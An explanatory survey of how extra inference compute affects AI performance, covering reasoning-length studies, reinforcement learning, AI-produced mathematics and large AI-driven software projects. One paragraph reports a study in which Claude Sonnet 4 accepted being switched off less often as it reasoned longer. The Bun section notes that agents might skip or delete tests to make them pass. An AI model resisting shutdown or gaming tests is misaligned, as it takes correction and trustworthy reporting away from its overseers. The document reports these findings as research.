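Zhao and colleagues found that a larger budget helped GPT-5 mini only when it had a search tool. They gave it 200 questions that normally take a lot of browsing. One asks for the title of a film discussed in a 2023 article, and identifies the article's author only as sharing a name with the winner of an architecture medal. With search, a larger budget raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and halved the share of false answers. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of false answers by more than ten percentage points. This is what one would expect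 if reasoning cannot supply information missing from both the weights and the prompt.

The reasoning chains in this study were only a few thousand tokens long, so it cannot show what a million tokens would do. But a larger budget seems unlikely to help a model name the winner of an obscure award if it did not learn the fact in training. Newer models may answer more such questions correctly, or be better at declining to answer when they can't, but both improvements come from training.

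### Simple tasks that models get wrong after thinking longer

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Most of the work came from a research fellowship run by Anthropic. The nine models tested were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the researchers built or chose tasks to bring out the effect. Their results therefore show that the effect exists, but not how common it is.

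The simplest task is counting. In one example, a person has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle says there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The question is how many fruits the person has. Claude Opus 4 almost always answered two when it did not reason, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code instead of a riddle, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The model often reached the simple answer while reasoning, but then went back to the irrelevant details and tried to use them.

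OpenAI's o3 was less easily distracted, but familiar wording misled it on questions that resembled well-known puzzles. One gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, but the question was how many rooms there were. The answer is one. When Gema and colleagues asked o3 for a set amount of reasoning, it did better on these questions if they contained more irrelevant material. The researchers suggest that this material made the famous puzzles harder to recognise, so o3 was less likely to apply complicated methods it had learned for them.

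Another task was to predict 500 students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. With short reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which are plausible influences but poor predictors in these data, and its predictions got worse. Qwen3-32B's predictions, however, improved with longer reasoning. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, all the models made smaller errors, and for most of them longer reasoning no longer made predictions worse. The examples showed which habits mattered in this group of students, something the models could not have worked out by thinking about students in general.

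The hardest puzzles were logic grids, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as where in a row the designer sits. An 8×8 grid takes about 6,400 tokens if every deduction succeeds, and the models could use up to 16,000 for reasoning. The results depended on how the researchers compared short and long reasoning. When they asked Opus 4 to reason for a particular length, its accuracy rose, fell, and then recovered as that length increased. When they let models choose how long to reason and compared five answers to each puzzle, the longer answers were consistently less accurate.

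Comparing answers whose length the model chose itself gives weaker evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes. A model that makes a mistake may then write more because it runs into contradictions. Gema and colleagues found that in the longest answers to the grid puzzles, models did a lot of second-guessing and tested one arrangement after another. Cutting such an answer short might not prevent the mistake.

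Other studies have found the same correlation. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers to each question from several reasoning models and sorted them by length. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the shorter answers were correct more often. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) similarly describe token count as an unreliable guide to reasoning quality.

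Forcing a model to continue gives better evidence about cause. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that prompts such as "Wait" raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. The paper attributes both effects to answers becoming more varied as the model continues. This variety at first makes the right answer more likely to appear, but later spreads the answers too widely. Accuracy was up to 20% higher when the same budget was used for separate attempts followed by a vote. But adding "Wait" to a finished answer is a crude way to use compute, because the model may have nothing left to check and its developers may never have trained it to continue from that point.

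Gema and colleagues also asked the models how they felt about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, and most results on the other safety questions were flat or noisy, so the drop was not a general effect of long reasoning.

Nobody appears to have published results from rerunning these tasks on models released in 2026. The AI Security Institute's study used newer models, but its generous scoring would have hidden any decline from longer reasoning. Frequent reviews made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do worse in Yang and colleagues' app workflows, but the reviews were a forced routine, not a longer chain of reasoning.

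### The gap between ordinary models and reasoning models

*Think Deep, Think Fast*, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, mainly examined whether a large inference budget could make up for a lack of reasoning training. It compared five general-purpose models with models trained to reason at length, using problems in mathematics, science and programming. The models had no separately trained verifier, so they had to vote among their own answers, score them, revise them, or combine them in more elaborate ways.

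The clearest comparison is between two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B and one that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The ordinary version scored lower even when it generated up to 256 answers per question, which took far more compute. Its score plateaued at a level Wang and colleagues call the "reasoning floor". They found that general-purpose models could not match reasoning models even with ten times the inference compute.

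The researchers also cut the reasoning models off early and asked for an immediate answer. The answers got worse the earlier the models were cut off, until the reasoning models did no better than the ordinary ones. So the advantage came from what the models wrote before answering. If it had come from knowing more mathematics, the models should have kept more of their advantage when they had to answer at once.

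Wang and colleagues' experiment does not establish their claim that ordinary models cannot escape the plateau however much compute they use, because a majority vote levels off even when coverage keeps rising. With a proof checker or good tests, the ordinary Llama might have continued to improve well beyond 256 attempts. Wang and colleagues also credit reinforcement learning for the reasoning models' success, but most of the ones they used had learned by imitating R1. The result shows that reasoning training in general is valuable, but it gives less evidence about how a developer should provide it.

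According to MIRI, an ordinary model of similar size would have needed about ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model on some mathematics and science benchmarks.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reinforcement learning directly by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems. It measured coverage instead of voting.

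With one attempt per problem, the trained models did much better. But as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On a mathematics and science benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts.

For example, a base model might solve one problem on 10% of its attempts and another on 1%. Training might raise the first rate to 90% but make the model stop using the unusual approach that the second problem needs, reducing the second rate to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate would rise from 5.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first.

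Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing abilities more reliable but does not add new ones, and can even narrow the range of problems the model can solve. Training a model on the reasoning of a stronger one did widen that range. To check whether the base models were just guessing, they looked at the hardest GSM8K problems (school mathematics questions) that one base model solved. On 24 of 25, the model reached at least one correct answer through valid reasoning.

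The interpretation of this finding depends partly on what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts, but reply that base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which people can afford. However, their tests cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a billion. If training raised the rate on some problem from one in a billion to one in ten, the model would have gained an ability for practical purposes, even if one could argue that the solution was already in the base model.

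*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. A curriculum gives the model easier problems before harder ones. The usual argument for a curriculum is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 hard problems once in a million attempts. A training run that makes 100 attempts at each problem has about a 90% chance of producing no successes, in which case the model would learn nothing about them. If practice on easier problems first raised the model's success rate to one in a thousand, the same run would produce about 100 successes.

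OpenAI's figures for how well its base models predict text provide some indirect evidence. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that these figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models. If so, later training can improve a base model a great deal. But those stages include more than reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't repeat Yue and colleagues' test without the base models. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

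Yue and colleagues used fairly small models and did not claim that their result would hold for all reinforcement learning. They suggested that larger-scale training, or training on tasks where a model acts over many turns, might produce new abilities. A user with a reliable verifier and enough compute for hundreds of attempts may get better results from the base model than from the trained one. Without a verifier, the trained model is the better choice, because the user can't pick out the base model's rare successes.

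### Improving beyond the budgets used in training

Even if a model has learned to reason, its training may limit how long it can reason usefully. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two cases. In the first, more compute per task improves results only up to the largest amount the model used on a task in training. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, results keep improving beyond that amount. If a developer trained a model with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, a million tokens would do no better than 100,000 in the first case. In the second, a million would help, and a billion might help more.

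An enormous training task could confuse this distinction, since a model learns little from a single task. Tillman therefore measures from an amount N, chosen so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N. This excludes a stray task only if the training run is large. In his example, ordinary tasks use 10¹⁷ operations and the stray one uses 10²¹, as much as 10,000 ordinary tasks. The run would need about a million ordinary tasks before the stray one used less than 1% of the compute.

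Tillman describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would have predicted. If f(x) is the performance that the trend below N predicts for a budget of x, then

slope = (actual performance at x − f(N)) / (f(x) − f(N))

A slope of 1 means that the earlier trend continues, and a slope of 0 means that compute beyond N adds nothing.

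Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, and that below this point each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 percentage points, so that the model scores 40% with 10,000 tokens and 50% with 100,000. Beyond N, its results might look like this:

| Tokens per task | Multiple of N | Score predicted by the trend | Actual score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% | 50% | – |
| 1 million | 10 | 60% | 58% | 0.8 |
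| 10 million | 100 | 70% | 62% | 0.6 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 80% | 62% | 0.4 |

If the score stops rising at 10 million tokens, the ceiling is 100. A model with no extrapolation would score 50% in every row.

The slope is only as reliable as the trend it is based on. Many curves bend for reasons unrelated to training budgets. For example, the model may have already solved every task within its reach, leaving only much harder ones. The slope would then fall below 1 even if the developer had trained the model on tasks of every length.

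Extrapolation matters to developers because training on long tasks is expensive. A run with a million attempts uses 100 billion tokens if each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, and 10 trillion if each takes 10 million. A developer whose models extrapolate well can train on short tasks and let customers pay for the long ones. Tillman thinks this probably speeds up the most impressive advances. It would also make dangerous abilities harder to test for, because they might appear only at budgets far above any the developer or tester had tried.

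Tillman believes that the earliest reasoning models, such as o1 and R1, could not extrapolate, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some domains. Early experiments with open models are consistent with his claim about the earliest models. *s1* (2025), which introduced adding "Wait", reports 57% on AIME with about 7,300 thinking tokens per problem. Every method it examined eventually stopped improving results, or failed because the model stopped responding to the instruction or filled its context window.

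Two findings are consistent with newer models extrapolating beyond the lengths they practised in training, but neither shows that they do. The AI Security Institute found that the newest models were still improving on hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and MIRI found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew from one half-year to the next. Tillman points out that outsiders do not know how much compute developers used per task in training. A model that improves up to 50 million tokens might therefore have practised on tasks of that length. The institute's harness also replaced old text with summaries, which could account for some of the gain. A proper test for extrapolation would require a laboratory to publish its training budgets or let an outside researcher see them.

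Tillman expects higher ceilings in fields like mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily detect that it has made some progress. A model that cannot detect whether its last hour of work improved an essay has little to guide the next hour. He expects extrapolation to spread to more fields as models learn to detect small differences in quality, and to improve as models get better at managing long contexts and working in groups.

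### Which of the older results still hold

The early plateaus of o1, R1 and the models in the "Wait" experiments are out of date as a general guide, at least for software and hacking, because they came from chains of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. The early experiments therefore used far fewer tokens than an hour of skilled work would need. Newer models have a higher limit, but MIRI still found a plateau in every period it examined.

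The factual recall results are the least likely to be out of date, but they matter less in practice now that users can usually give the model a search tool. Accuracy on simple tasks may no longer fall with longer reasoning, because developers could have trained their models to ignore irrelevant details. Only a new test would show whether they have.

The reasoning floor no longer matters much for ordinary models, since few people would now choose one for a hard problem. But the same kind of gap exists between reasoning models with different amounts of training. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. MIRI found that on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more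 per token, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it to do well.

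## What the largest budgets have achieved in mathematics and software

The best evidence that large inference budgets help comes from mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the work. In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades and did months' worth of work on large programs. Some of these successes took a great deal of compute, but others took surprisingly little and mostly show that the models had improved.

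### Selected successes and fixed lists

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an AI system produced the mathematical arguments, while OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and write the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Noam Brown acknowledged that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company did not disclose how many or what the failures had cost.

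Selected successes like these show that a system can sometimes solve such problems, but not how often. If OpenAI tried 12 problems, its model can solve most of the famous problems it is likely to be given. If OpenAI tried 1,000, the model failed on 99% of them, and a customer with one particular problem would have little reason to pay for an attempt.

A tester can measure how often a system succeeds by choosing the problems in advance, giving each one the same budget, and reporting every failure. The success rate applies only to similar problems attempted with the same harness and budget.

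### 68 open problems at $300 each

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on a fixed list of 68 problems posed or popularised by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from the 652 still open in August 2026 because they seemed especially difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them by a person would have deserved a paper in a leading journal.

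Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could run programs, delegate work to other agents, keep notes, and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checked that the proof was valid and proved the intended statement.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was not yet public, solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, and each took about 15 hours. Every other attempt ran out of budget. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000 on average.

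A pricing mistake gives some idea of what a larger budget would have done. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra found one more solution with the extra money, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

The test may underestimate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem. The ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result not yet in Lean's standard library.

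### What more attempts added

Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and several versions of the harness. These attempts followed no fixed plan, so their results do not count as a benchmark score. The table includes the attempts from the first run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
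| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run, and raised the number of solved problems from two in that run to five. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went on failed attempts.

As on the benchmarks where repeated attempts bring slow gains, the problems varied widely in difficulty. Astra solved two of them every time, so one attempt was enough. Repeated attempts helped on three more and didn't help on the other 56. Three failures are weak evidence about any one problem, since Astra would fail three times in a row about half the time on a problem it solves 20% of the time. But if many of the 56 had been like that, Astra would have solved some of them.

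Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing how to build sets whose largest number is as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes. The checker accepted the proof, but Bloom still had to work out what it meant, and found a more natural way to express it.

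Separate attempts sometimes found different solutions. At first sight, the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and so do the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 look essentially the same.

Others soon solved problems that Astra had failed to solve. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

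### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims a full solution in 63% of the families and a solution to special cases in another 27%. If these claims are right, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

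OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts this time, which makes this release more informative than the ten results in August. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether the failures were the hardest problems or whether a different selection of problems would have given a similar success rate. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%.

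Computers have checked some of the proofs. Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results, or about 156 of the 372, came with a complete Lean proof. Hindustan Times reports 127 solved problems. The two sources may have counted different things, and OpenAI was still adding Lean proofs. A proof checker cannot establish that the formal statements match the original problems, and nobody had confirmed that they did when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October.

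Experts need to check the proofs that have no Lean version, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but stressed that its involvement did not validate the results.

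Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs. One might expect a large search to find mainly counterexamples, because a computer can often test a proposed counterexample directly.

The average result took surprisingly little compute, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. The average appears to cover only the solved problems. If the unsolved ones took as long, including them would raise the average to about 32 hours per result, or $1,100 to $11,000 on the same rough estimate.

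OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, among the exceptions.

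If OpenAI's account is right, most of these results are due more to the model than to large budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two versions of Claude Fable 5 could each use up to $300 on each Erdős problem, and they solved none. A newer model apparently solved hundreds of open problems, many with a budget of the same order of magnitude.

OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is better evidence of what a very large budget can achieve. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the equations break down. OpenAI's agents produced a proof that it can. They took about 88 hours to find the argument and 17 more to write and check it in Lean, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, said the problem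 was "apparently" solved but the proof still needed examination.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* contrasts the single agents that produced most of the manuscripts with the large swarm used for Navier–Stokes, which reportedly cost millions of dollars. The swarm may well have been necessary, but showing that would require running the same model on the same problem with smaller budgets.

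### Test, repair, repeat

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes how AI models can keep working on a large software project for a long time. SWE stands for software engineering. The method relies on tests that the models can write and run themselves. Suppose the task is to replace a program that converts documents to PDF. The work might go like this:

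1. The system collects thousands of documents, runs the old program on them, and saves the results.
2. It writes a first version of the new program and runs it on the same documents.
3. It compares the results, picks a group of failures that seem to have the same cause, and changes the code.
4. It runs all the tests again, in case the change broke something else, and goes back to the failures that remain.
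5. Once most of the tests pass, it adds harder documents and continues.

A bad decision rarely ruins the work here, because a later test will probably reveal it. In the earlier formula for long tasks, testing raises the share of errors that the model repairs. Greenblatt argues that an AI system that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes could in principle work on a task of any length. The tests may contain mistakes too, so he suggests having several AI agents write separate sets of tests, or improving the tests as the work goes on.

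Greenblatt tried this on two projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. His system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One program matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it lacked features and had bugs. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing instructions, and he sometimes had to restate the system's priorities or tell it to keep going.

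Greenblatt reports on both of the large software projects he tried, which is more informative than reporting a single hand-picked success. But two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and he does not name them, so other people cannot inspect the programs. He found AI systems especially good at reproducing existing software. Epoch AI and METR have a benchmark for this kind of work, called MirrorCode, and results were forthcoming when he wrote.

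The code itself was poor. A program can pass all its tests and still be full of duplicated or confusing code that makes later changes difficult. Greenblatt found that a lack of judgement about how to organise software limited its quality even when the task was precisely specified. He later developed methods that he thought would have made most of the code acceptable, though still not great.

### Three kinds of task

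Greenblatt divides tasks into three classes according to who can check the result:

- **Tasks the AI system can check itself**, cheaply and while it works, such as reproducing a program whose output it can compare with the original.
- **Tasks that only the developer can readily check**, for training or evaluation. An exam question with a hidden answer is an example.
- **Tasks that are hard for anyone to check**, such as choosing a promising direction for research.

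Greenblatt thinks AI systems are much better at the first class than at the second, and that their performance on the second and third is closer, even though developers can train a model directly on the second class but not easily on the third. His explanation is that developers can use easy checks to train the model, and the finished model can then use them to keep improving its work on a particular task. Tasks in the second class have only the first advantage.

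Greenblatt gave the sizes of these gaps as an impression and did not measure them. The AI Security Institute's results on Humanity's Last Exam fit the idea, since resubmitting answers helped far more when the harness reported whether the answers were correct. That feedback effectively moved the questions from the second class into the first.

Even reliable checks that are easy to run help less when a task needs new ideas. A test can show that a program is ten times too slow, but not which algorithm would make it fast. The system can find small speedups one by one, but if the only solution is a different design, the first steps towards it may make the test results worse. Greenblatt's examples of programs that are hard to build through small improvements are algorithm-heavy software and systems that run many processes at once. In his one trial on AI research, where finding good ideas mattered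 more, the system made only about a week's progress.

### Long projects, but low reliability

Greenblatt's main estimates concern tasks that are easy to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. He used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. He estimated that the public models of March 2026 had a horizon of between one month and several years on these tasks, assuming that the AI system could spend about as much as the human work would cost. He thought this was about 20 times their horizon on METR's own tasks.

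He expected the horizon to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026 if the system has to succeed half the time, but only hours or days if it has to succeed 90% of the time.

Random mistakes alone would not produce such a large drop. If every hour of work carried the same small risk of failure, the horizon at 90% reliability would be about 15% of the horizon at 50%, so a two-year horizon would shrink to about three and a half months. Greenblatt says that success depends mostly on which task the system gets, not on luck within a task. Some fairly short tasks presumably contain something the system cannot do, such as a part that is hard to test. The system would probably fail those tasks again if it retried them, so spending more on repeated attempts may not improve reliability much.

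### Moving half a million lines of code

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the largest software projects that AI agents have completed. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage much of the memory themselves. Mistakes in managing memory had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate it.

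A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the company had an interest in the outcome.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, and other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another corrected it. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, which Sumner thought would make them less likely to accept its mistakes.

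When the copies had translated every file, none of the program worked. They fixed the errors that stopped it from compiling, got the main commands to run, and started on Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports. He also confirmed that the tests were really running, since a system trying to pass tests might skip or delete them.

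The project needed human supervision as well as a large budget. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and early on some ran commands that interfered with the others' work. Sumner had to forbid those commands and divide the copies into four groups. He monitored the project for most of the 11 days, and when he saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

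The tests still missed 19 faults that the translation had introduced, which users and developers found later. Most were in code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Claude had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the finished product. The program worked in the version that developers use for testing, but part of it broke in the version for users. Sumner's team fixed all 19, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

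The Rust version of Bun is now in real use. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, found evidence of it in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The project was unusually well suited to a large budget. The old program already defined almost all of the new one's intended behavior, and people had spent years writing tests for it. Bun's developers had written those tests in TypeScript, which both versions can run, so the same tests could check both. Designing a new product would have required many decisions that no existing test could check. Sumner wrote about the project after it had succeeded, so the account can't show how often such translations fail.

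### When memory matters as much as budget

No single copy of Claude could have kept all of Bun's code in its context at once. The written guides let a copy working on one file follow decisions made about another. The harness split a very long project into many short ones, so each copy had only a small job. The project is therefore weak evidence of compute extrapolation.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI systems can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, suggest how much a harness can matter. On the day OpenAI launched the model, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% in its standard harness and 99.9% in another that used OpenAI's own tools for managing context. This 37-point difference is three times the largest average gain that the AI Security Institute found from increasing token budgets. The comparison is only rough, because the two studies used different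 models and tests, and the harnesses may have differed in more than memory. But a system that doesn't retain a record of what it has already tried can waste a large token budget repeating itself.

Better memory does not always help. Adamczewski and Bloom note that an agent with persistent memory and helper agents did no better than a basic one with few tools on an earlier set of open mathematical conjectures. Greenblatt thinks the harness matters mainly when a task would fill at least a third of the model's context. That would explain why the harness mattered so much for Bun, but not why it made no difference on the conjectures, unless the agents ran out of useful ideas before they ran out of memory.

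## What extra performance costs in money and time

The additional attempts on Erdős's problems cost about 11 times as much as the benchmark run and produced three more solutions. Whether more spending is worthwhile depends on how fast the cost of each further gain rises and how much cheaper the same result would be next year.

### Reading a chart with a logarithmic cost axis

Most charts of inference compute have a logarithmic cost axis, on which $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 are evenly spaced. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord points out that a straight rising line on such a chart means rapidly worsening value, even though it looks like steady progress, because each equal gain in performance multiplies the cost by the same factor.

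Suppose a system scores 40% on a benchmark at $1 per task, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 percentage points. It scores 50% at $10, 60% at $100, and so on up to 90% at $100,000. The last 10 points alone add $90,000 to the cost of each task. In general,

cost multiplier = 10^(points to gain / points per tenfold increase)

Modest differences in slope therefore make enormous differences in cost. At the 11.7 points per tenfold increase that the AI Security Institute measured on FrontierMath, gaining 50 points would multiply the cost by about 19,000. At the 6.3 points for Humanity's Last Exam, it would multiply the cost by about 86 million. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows a much steeper slope. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reads the chart as showing a rise from around 20% to around 80% on AIME for a hundredfold increase in inference compute. That is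 30 points per tenfold increase, at which rate gaining 50 points would multiply the cost by only 46.

The line cannot stay straight indefinitely because scores cannot exceed 100%. Ord notes that the curves usually look straight between about 20% and 80% and form an S over a wider range. This shape is commonly modeled with a logistic curve, where each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If the system in the example gains 10 points per tenfold increase when its score is near 50%, that factor is about 1.5. Going from 40% to 90% raises the odds from 2:3 to 9:1, which takes six and a half tenfold increases, so the $1 task would cost about $3 million instead of $100,000. Reaching 99% would cost a million times as much as reaching 90%. Other curves flatten well below 100%, and no budget can raise the score above that level.

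A straight line also reveals little about how clever the method is. Running a model thousands of times and counting a problem as solved if any answer is correct produces a similar line, so OpenAI's charts could not show whether o1 did better than brute force, though Ord guessed that it did.

To compare two models fairly, a tester has to run both at the same cost. OpenAI's results for o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people, did not provide such a comparison. The version of o3 that scored 88% used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person would charge about $3. OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for this benchmark, which presumably raised its score.

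Ord would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau than by a line that only moves to the left. Moving the line left makes every score cheaper by the same factor. With a factor of 10, the cost of scoring 90% in the example falls from $100,000 to $10,000. Doubling the slope instead, to 20 points per tenfold increase in spending, cuts that cost to about $316. On a chart from METR of machine-learning research tasks, extra hours raised people's scores much more steeply than those of the 2024 AI models.

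### How much progress came from spending more

A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. If a $100 million training run produces a model that does a billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each. But if a new model is better only because it writes 30 times as many tokens, a task that used to cost 10 cents costs $3 every time anyone runs it. Ord argues that much of the progress since the first reasoning models has been of this second kind. In his view, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which users have to pay for.

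Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning itself yields little improvement for the compute it uses. On AIME, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score only from about 33% to 66%. Scores rose about half as steeply as they did with inference compute, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs account for much of the benefit, but puts little weight on the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts contain few data points, and the company had removed the numbers from the compute axes. Training methods have probably improved since then. In one study, at much smaller scale, performance rose more than twice as steeply with a newer method as with an older one.

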